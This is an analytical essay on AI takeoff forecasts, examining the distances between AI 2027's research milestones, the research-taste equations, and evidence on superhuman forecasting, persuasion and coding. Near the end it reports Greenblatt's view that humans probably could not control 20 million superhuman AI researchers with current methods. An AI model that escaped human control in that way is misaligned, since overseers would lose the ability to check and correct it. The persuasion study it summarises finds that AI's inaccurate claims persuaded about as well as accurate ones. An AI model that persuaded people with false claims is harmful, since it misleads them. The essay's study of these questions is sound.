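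The forecasters avoid this by extrapolating. They look at how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures, and assume that taste keeps improving in a similar way beyond it. The 9.3 SDs are then a distance along their trend line, so no human needs to have reached that level.

Chess shows that such a distance can be meaningful when the scale doesn't depend on people. An average player has about 1500 Elo points and Carlsen peaked at 2882, a gap of 1,382. A program twice that gap above Carlsen would have a rating of 5,646. The best program of 2020 had 3558, only about a quarter of the way from Carlsen to a "superintelligent" chess player. A rating of 5,646 may also be impossible, since ratings stop rising once play is perfect, as they did in Hex. A SIAR could likewise be impossible if even perfect research taste were less than 9.3 SDs above the median.

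Kokotajlo and Lifland expect far more room for improvement than that in research. In AI 2027, they suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best humans, which they loosely equate with a SIAR. But by their later formula, the best researcher from a million companies of 1,000 people would be at only about 6 SDs, and reaching 9.3 SDs would take 100 billion times as many companies. The later definition of a SIAR is therefore much stricter than the earlier description, unless taste rises faster with rarity than they assumed.

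They argue that intuitive judgement is justified because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also distrust the main alternative, equations fitted to past efficiency gains, because these can miss abilities that older methods would never have reached. Their example is that Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best programs. They want milestones to complement such equations rather than replace them.

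This is a reasonable defence of using rough milestones, but it doesn't justify treating 9.3 SDs as a measurement. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand, then wonders how deep it is miles from shore. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted their model less on progress after automation than on the date of automation, and that he expected little new evidence about that progress within a year.

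## How much effective compute separates the milestones?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the distances between their milestones in two ways. For AI 2027, they guessed how many years human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next. For the later AI Futures Model, they estimated how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows, and calculated the distances from that rate.

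### Years of human work

The takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 covers the milestones from the superhuman coder to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, assuming a fixed number of researchers and fixed hardware. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time |
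|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5× rising to 25× | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25× rising to 250× | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250× rising to 2,000× | 0.16 years |

The 4-year estimate is based on four cases. The first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher (15%), because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. It might only need new training tasks, which humans could build in about 2 years (25%). If those tasks also took much more compute than the company had, researchers would first need to make training more efficient, which might take 5 years (30%). Finally, the AI might need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from fewer examples (30%). Kokotajlo and Lifland again guess 5 years for this, because AI researchers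 overcame many similar barriers in the previous decade.

For the step to a SIAR they use a formula. They assume that every doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of an AI's research by the same factor. By the time an AI matches the company's median researcher, they estimate, humans will have put in the equivalent of 10 years of work at the 2025 pace. Matching the best researcher takes another 5 years, which raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. A SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as that person is above the median, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

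15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

This result depends heavily on the guess of 5 years for progress within the human range, which has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Putting 1 year into the formula gives 2.3 years for the step to a SIAR, and putting in 25 gives 394 years. That range is almost exactly the interval in the table, so this one guess accounts for nearly all of the stated uncertainty about progress above the human range.

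They measure the last step in multiples of the jump from SAR to SIAR. Matching the ASI standard in AI research takes a bit less than one jump, because the comparison is with a whole field instead of one company. Extending that ability to all other cognitive tasks takes about half a jump, since they expect much of the skill to transfer. They estimate 1.5 jumps in total, with an interval of 0.3 to 7.5. The median inputs give about 80 years, and their simulation, which draws the inputs at random, gives a median of 95 years. They think the upper figure of a million years is probably too high.

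To turn human-only years into calendar time, they let the speed-up grow exponentially during each step. If it starts at M₁ and ends at M₂, then

calendar time = (human-only years / M₁) × (1 − M₁/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

For the step from SAR to SIAR, this is 19/25 × 0.9/2.3, or 0.3 years. The three steps add up to 118 years of human work, but the forecast's median for all three is about one year.

The speed-ups are at least as uncertain as the years. To estimate the 25-fold speed-up from a SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed the ways it could help and multiplied the effects together. This gave 417, which they rejected as too high. Two other methods, based on small surveys, gave 26 and 24. One used the survey of eight people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that put the gap in research taste at 3.25 times, with a median answer of 6.25 times for all research skills. But the superhuman coder's speed-up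 of 5 still rests on the method that produced 417, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this is a reason to lower it.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that getting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would take 19 years if humans did the research without AI help, but only 0.3 calendar years with AI speeding it up. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch disagreed mainly about the speed-up. Three of them gave a combined median of 11.5 human-only years, but expected the step to take one calendar year.

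The dates in the AI 2027 story aren't separate evidence for these figures. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but the team used it mainly to explain their reasoning. They made few changes to the story's pace because such changes would have required a lot of rewriting.

### From compute to research taste

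The AI Futures Model replaces the guesses about human-only years with a chain of equations. Here E is effective compute, S is the efficiency of the software, and s is the AI's research taste in SDs above the company's median researcher:

1. E = training compute × S
2. s = k × log₁₀(E) + a constant
3. taste = 3.7^(s / 3.1)
4. research effort = taste × experiment throughput
5. yearly growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

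In the second equation, each OOM of effective compute adds k SDs of taste. The third converts SDs into the value a researcher gets from each experiment. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 SDs above the median researcher and gets 3.7 times as much value. In the fifth, software gets harder to improve as it gets better, at a rate set by β. Better software raises E, which raises taste, which speeds up the search for better software.

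The slope k matters most for what happens above human level. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasters estimated it from historical data on how quickly AI moved through the human range on various measures. Their median parameters make taste grow as E^0.248 and set β at 0.315. Each OOM therefore multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or 1.77. One SD multiplies it by 3.7^(1/3.1), or 1.53, so the slope is about 1.35 SDs per OOM.

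The AI Futures Model's figure is close to the 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude in Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures are extrapolated from AI's past progress through the human range. Greenblatt's SDs also refer to a whole profession, while the AI Futures Model's refer to one company's researchers.

We can now express the distances in OOMs, leaving out the model's limit on how good taste can get:

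| Step | Increase in taste | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher to best researcher | 3.7× | 2.3 OOMs |
| Best researcher (SAR) to SIAR | 14× | 4.6 OOMs |
| SIAR to ASI, if it takes the 1.5 jumps guessed in AI 2027 | 51× | 6.9 OOMs |

By this count, Greenblatt's median of 6 OOMs in the first year would take a SAR past the SIAR milestone but only about halfway to ASI. The distance from SAR to ASI is 11.5 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has room to improve by 6 to 16 OOMs, which puts ASI near the middle of their range. If the true figure is near the bottom, better software alone would not reach ASI.

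The newer distances are also much larger than those in AI 2027. In the older forecast, cumulative effort grows from 15 to 34 years of human work between SAR and SIAR. S grows as effort^(1/β) (fifth equation), so this increase would improve software only 13-fold, or 1.1 OOMs. To cover 4.6 OOMs, cumulative effort would have to grow 28-fold, adding about 400 years of work instead of 19. This comparison mixes two models, but it is consistent with the AI Futures Project's explanation that the newer forecast is slower mostly because taste improves more slowly with effective compute.

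### Does each doubling come sooner?

Lifland and Kokotajlo ask whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research, while compute and the amount of coding stay fixed. Progress in the model can then accelerate only if taste improves faster than discoveries get harder to find.

With the median parameters, doubling an AI's taste takes 2^(1/0.248), or about 16 times the effective compute. All of that has to come from software. But when software is 16 times as efficient, the same percentage improvement takes 16^0.315, or about 2.4 times the research effort. The company has twice the effort and needs 2.4 times as much, so software improves at 83% of its earlier pace, and the next doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last. In one formula, the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is

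2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

If the ratio is below 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. This happens in 38% of their simulations. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027, where each took about 70% as long as the last.

The median result is close to the threshold, and a modest change in the slope would cross it. This table keeps β, the value of an SD and the initial pace of software progress the same, and varies only the slope:

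| Slope (SDs per OOM) | OOMs from SAR to SIAR | Each doubling of taste takes | Time from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 65% longer than the last | 2.8× |
| 1.2 (Redwood Research) | 5.2 | 35% longer | 1.4× |
| 1.35 (median parameters) | 4.6 | 20% longer | 1× |
| 1.7 | 3.6 | as long as the last | 0.5× |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 30% shorter | 0.15× |

Going from 1.0 to 1.7 SDs per OOM makes the step about five times as fast. Greenblatt's evidence from exams, programming contests and brain size supports anything from 0.8 to 6 SDs per OOM, so it doesn't determine which row is right. The last row roughly reproduces the acceleration in AI 2027, but only the brain-size comparison and one unusually narrow exam support its slope.

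Crossing the threshold matters less than the word "singularity" suggests, because a SIAR is fewer than four doublings of taste above the best human. Over so few doublings, it makes little difference if each takes slightly more or less time than the one before. A steeper slope matters mainly because it reduces the number of OOMs needed.

In the full model, compute keeps growing and better coding helps a little, so progress can be fast even when taste alone would not accelerate it. Outcomes range from reaching ASI a few months after SAR to an intelligence explosion that stalls until the company gets more chips.

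### Would 9 SDs mean ideas 50 times better?

A SIAR is 9.3 SDs above the median researcher, three times as far as the best researcher, so its research taste in the model is 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's. One reader who worked through the equations said they had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median would find research ideas 50 times better.

The forecasters have some evidence that the exponential curve is right for people. They surveyed 12 researchers and compared the value of an SD between the 90th percentile and the top with its average value between the median and the top. If the curve is exponential, the two should be equal. The median ratio was 1.01 for a company with 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one with 100. Lifland advises treating this result with great caution. Even a much larger survey would cover only people the respondents had worked with, and none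 of those people are anywhere near 9 SDs.

SDs are only an intermediate step in the model, so it doesn't require anyone to exist at 9 SDs. If we combine the second and third equations, SDs cancel out, and each OOM of effective compute multiplies taste by 1.77. The estimate depends on whether that continues for another 4.6 OOMs after AI passes the best human. The survey provides no evidence on this, and the historical data on AI mostly come from below that level.

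The result also depends on the value of an SD within the human range. If the gap between the median and best researchers is fourfold, as Lifland more recently estimated, and the slope stays at 1.35 SDs per OOM, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, instead of 20%.

Readers have pointed to other ways the chain could fail. Taste comes partly from experience with experiments, and old experience becomes less useful as a field moves on to new problems. An AI might then need many new experiments to maintain its taste, whereas in the model taste depends only on effective compute. But a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, which would make progress faster than the model predicts.

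### The ceiling

The model also caps taste, so the curve eventually falls below an exponential. The difference is small around the human range. The AI Futures Project finds that the cap usually slows the approach to ASI somewhat but doesn't greatly change it.

This depends on the limit of ability being far above the best humans. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence would choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans. They see no sharp fall in returns at the top of the human range, and no reason to think people are near the limit. They compare this to a pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for several days, which will probably stay for days more, not minutes or centuries. By the same reasoning, the range of ability we haven't seen should be about as large as the range we have.

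The analogy is a reason to expect some room above the best human, but the 3.7-fold range among a company's researchers is far smaller than 1,000-fold. The figures in the table of distances put an ASI at 14 × 51, or about 700, times the best human's taste. If the ceiling were only 1,000 times, an ASI would be close to it, and the last few doublings of taste would need far more than the usual 1.2 OOMs each. If the ceiling were 100 times, no amount of effective compute would produce an ASI.

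### From research to everything else

Taste in AI research isn't enough for TED-AI or ASI. The forecasters acknowledge that their conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough, and they can't do much better without data on how the two are related above expert level.

AI 2027 allowed half a jump for extending ASI-level skill from research to everything else. At the newer slope, half a jump is 2.3 OOMs, about as much as separates a median researcher from the best one. This gap would disappear if superhuman research skill transferred perfectly, but it could be several times larger if the skill transferred badly to work with little data or slow feedback.

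### How long the distance takes

In December 2025, the model's median time from an automated coder to ASI was about 5 years with Lifland's parameters. Lifland's own median was about 2 years, and Kokotajlo's was about 1.5.

| Automated coder to ASI | Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Within 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland adjusts for factors other than research taste. He expects AI to automate chip design and production, along with much of the wider economy, which would give the company more compute. He also thinks the company would shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Much of the difference between 5 years and 2 therefore comes from influences the model leaves out, and part of it isn't software progress.

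In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, but the gap between the milestones did not noticeably shrink. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Their reasons mostly concerned coding, such as faster growth in METR's time horizons and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6, and included no new evidence about how fast taste improves above human level.

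In the model, the dates of the milestones and the distances between them are linked. The forecasters assumed that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. Among the simulations from December 2025 that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in AI 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right. He suspects that if automation comes late, companies will have so much compute by then that progress afterwards could be extremely fast.

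### A model without research taste

METR's simpler model of February 2026 has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Its main output is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which follows an S-curve:

share automated = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v measures how quickly automation rises with compute. METR's educated guess is that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation then takes 3.0 to 8.4 OOMs. After that, each further tenfold reduction in the remaining human work takes another 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs, and the automated share never reaches 100%.

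These distances all lie at or below the level of the best human researchers, so METR offers the model as a forecast of when the automated coder or the SAR will arrive, not of the time from SAR to ASI. METR acknowledges that progress could be faster than predicted if superhuman taste makes AI research orders of magnitude more efficient.

By leaving out research taste, METR avoids the least certain part of the AI Futures Model and can still forecast a large increase in effective compute. In most of its simulations, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, a gain of 3 to 7 OOMs. At 1.35 SDs per OOM, that would improve an AI's research taste by 4 to 9 SDs, but METR's model cannot represent such a gain once AI can do nearly all the tasks.

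## Does ability beyond human experts keep paying?

A system can become much more capable without getting much better results. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. Six OOMs would add about 8 SDs of research taste at the AI Futures Model's rate of 1.35 SDs per OOM. The model also assumes that each SD makes an experiment about one and a half times as valuable. That assumption could be wrong even if the model is right about how fast research taste improves.

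### Reasons to expect more

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that the best research scientist at an AI company gets much more out of the company's compute than the median one does. If returns are still large at the top of the human range, we shouldn't expect them to vanish just above it. He gives no data for this, though it is consistent with the survey behind AI 2027, which put the gap in research taste at 3.25 times. He also warns that 6 SDs above the best person is further than the whole distance from the median to the best. Returns could fall steeply just past the human range even if differences between people show no sign of it.

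More skilled forecasters can predict events further ahead. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, tested superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. They could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

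Another argument comes from error rates. When a task is a chain of independent steps, a small fall in the error rate can greatly raise the chance of finishing it:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from about 37% to 90%, assuming that errors are independent and any error causes failure. Another tenfold cut in errors adds only 9 points on the 100-step task, but it raises the chance of completing a 1,000-step task from about 37% to 90%. Greater reliability therefore remains valuable as long as there are longer tasks worth doing.

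Checking can also reduce mistakes without greater ability. If a team catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, workers who get 99% of steps right will produce work with 99.9% of steps right. An AI that makes fewer mistakes is therefore most useful where mistakes are hard to notice.

### Noise, experiments and other people

Some outcomes are partly random, and no amount of ability removes the randomness. Suppose an event has a chance p of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability q. A common way to score the forecast is to square the difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average the score is

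expected error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If the true chance of an event is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a forecaster who says 60%, a difference of less than 5%.

But the 70% may reflect missing information. Perhaps half of the events that look 70% likely are really 95% likely and the other half 45%. A forecaster who could tell them apart would have an average error of about 0.15. The noise is a fixed limit only for a forecaster who can't learn more about the event.

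Experiments impose a different limit. If a project spends 40% of its time waiting for results, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 2.2 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed can make it more than 2.5 times as fast. A better researcher can raise that limit by needing fewer experiments, but the remaining ones still take time. Work that depends on other people has a similar limit, because customers, voters and colleagues decide at their own pace.

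The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people already perform close to the limit in many areas (the passage is quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). They think there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks where AI will "blow past human performance" as it did in chess. On the rest, they think most of the remaining error is unavoidable.

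They made two testable predictions. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

### Forecasting in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 AI bots in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the professionals' predictions into one team forecast and the leading bots' predictions into another. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 it had scored −20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

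The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots, and a bot came third in the spring of 2026. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, though, and a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a larger benchmark. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to relying on the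 2024 predictions as a baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) describes another problem with some ForecastBench questions. Forecasters answering them receive the current price from a prediction market, which is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability. By August 2026 no forecaster had demonstrably beaten that price, not even the leading AI system or the median superforecast. If nobody can be shown to do better than copying the price, we can't learn much from those questions about ability beyond the human level.

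The forecasting prediction held narrowly through most of 2026. AI matched very good human forecasters on ordinary questions but did not do much better than them. Most of the tests also mixed geopolitics with business, sport and science.

Whether AI will now level off is a separate dispute. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues. Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign that little predictable variation remains. Alexander replies that the percentages understate the gain. A model that used both teams' records beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market gained another 0.4. By that measure, the market's extra insight helped half as much as knowing who was playing.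 Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will end up far ahead of the best people.

Some human errors are clearly systematic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. A forecaster who understood the subject better could presumably correct such a consistent error. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Conditional questions matter most for decisions, and AI's results on ordinary questions may not carry over to them.

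AI that only matches people can still be very valuable. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed and capacity and says its judgement is generally worse than people's.

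One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said he couldn't multiply his money by as much again because his AI had already taken the easy profits. Being slightly better than other traders earned him a very large return, but only until the mispriced bets ran out.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who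 had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
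| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters shifted opinion by 3.6 points more than random people did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 more than the debaters did. On this measure, returns did not flatten at the top of the human range. The debaters still lost after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

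AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted the shift in opinion, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The AI beat the debaters through superhuman speed, and there is no sign that it found arguments they could not have thought of.

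That source of advantage may not grow much more in text. Six messages of 294 words take seven or eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. If an AI wrote three times as much, a person reading at that pace couldn't finish it in that time.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

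The fourth experiment comes closest to testing the prediction about self-interest. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence. Giving money away goes against one's own interest only mildly when the sum is at most a pound and many people like supporting a charity. The experiments are evidence against the view that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, but they don't show that AI could talk someone into a ruinous decision when a skilled human could not.

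### More code than software

In Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the limit comes from the rest of the production process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. These are the estimated increases for developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents:

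| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. New apps became more common in the four app marketplaces studied, including Apple's and Google's, but people's total use of newly launched apps did not increase in any of them.

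Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not easily at all. In a simplified version with a single stage, where code and review matter equally and both start at 1:

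output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by 26%.

These results don't forecast the effects of superhuman AI, because the data cover 2022 to 2026, when people still did much of the reviewing and decided what to release. An AI that reviewed code better than any person would remove the bottleneck of human review, and full automation of AI research assumes that AI can do this work too. The study also counts releases without directly measuring their quality, so an excellent program counts the same as a useless one. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which would include most of the code for AI research.

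The result for app use could be more durable. It may be due to poor apps or to the time people take to find good ones, and the data don't show which. Better AI would fix poor quality, but people would still have limited time each day to spend on apps.

### What Greenblatt's population could do

Greenblatt imagines that after 6 OOMs there would be 20 million AI researchers who think at 200 times human speed and are about 6 SDs above the best human. He is certain that together they would vastly outperform the rest of the world at cognitive work. He expects this to matter in most domains people care about, because he believes thinking is their main bottleneck.

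He also thinks humans probably couldn't control such a population with methods like today's unless they had trustworthy AI systems much better than the current ones. With strict limits on speed and numbers, and a lead of 4 SDs instead of 6, he thinks extensive human checking might just barely work. If he is right, the last 2 SDs would matter a lot to the people trying to supervise the systems, whatever they added to the research.

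His boldest estimate is about a 50% chance that the population could, within a year and without further AI progress, match the impact of extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing. Atomically precise manufacturing is a hypothetical technology for building things by positioning individual atoms or molecules. He says he feels "very uncertain" and that his view could easily shift a great deal.

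A ceiling in one field wouldn't necessarily refute him, since he points out that AI systems could often reach a goal by another route. A company that can't predict which design will work can sometimes build all of them. Physical experiments are harder to avoid, but one route he includes is quickly building far more compute to run simulations. If the simulations weren't accurate enough to replace laboratory work, 20 million brilliant researchers would still have to wait for laboratory results.
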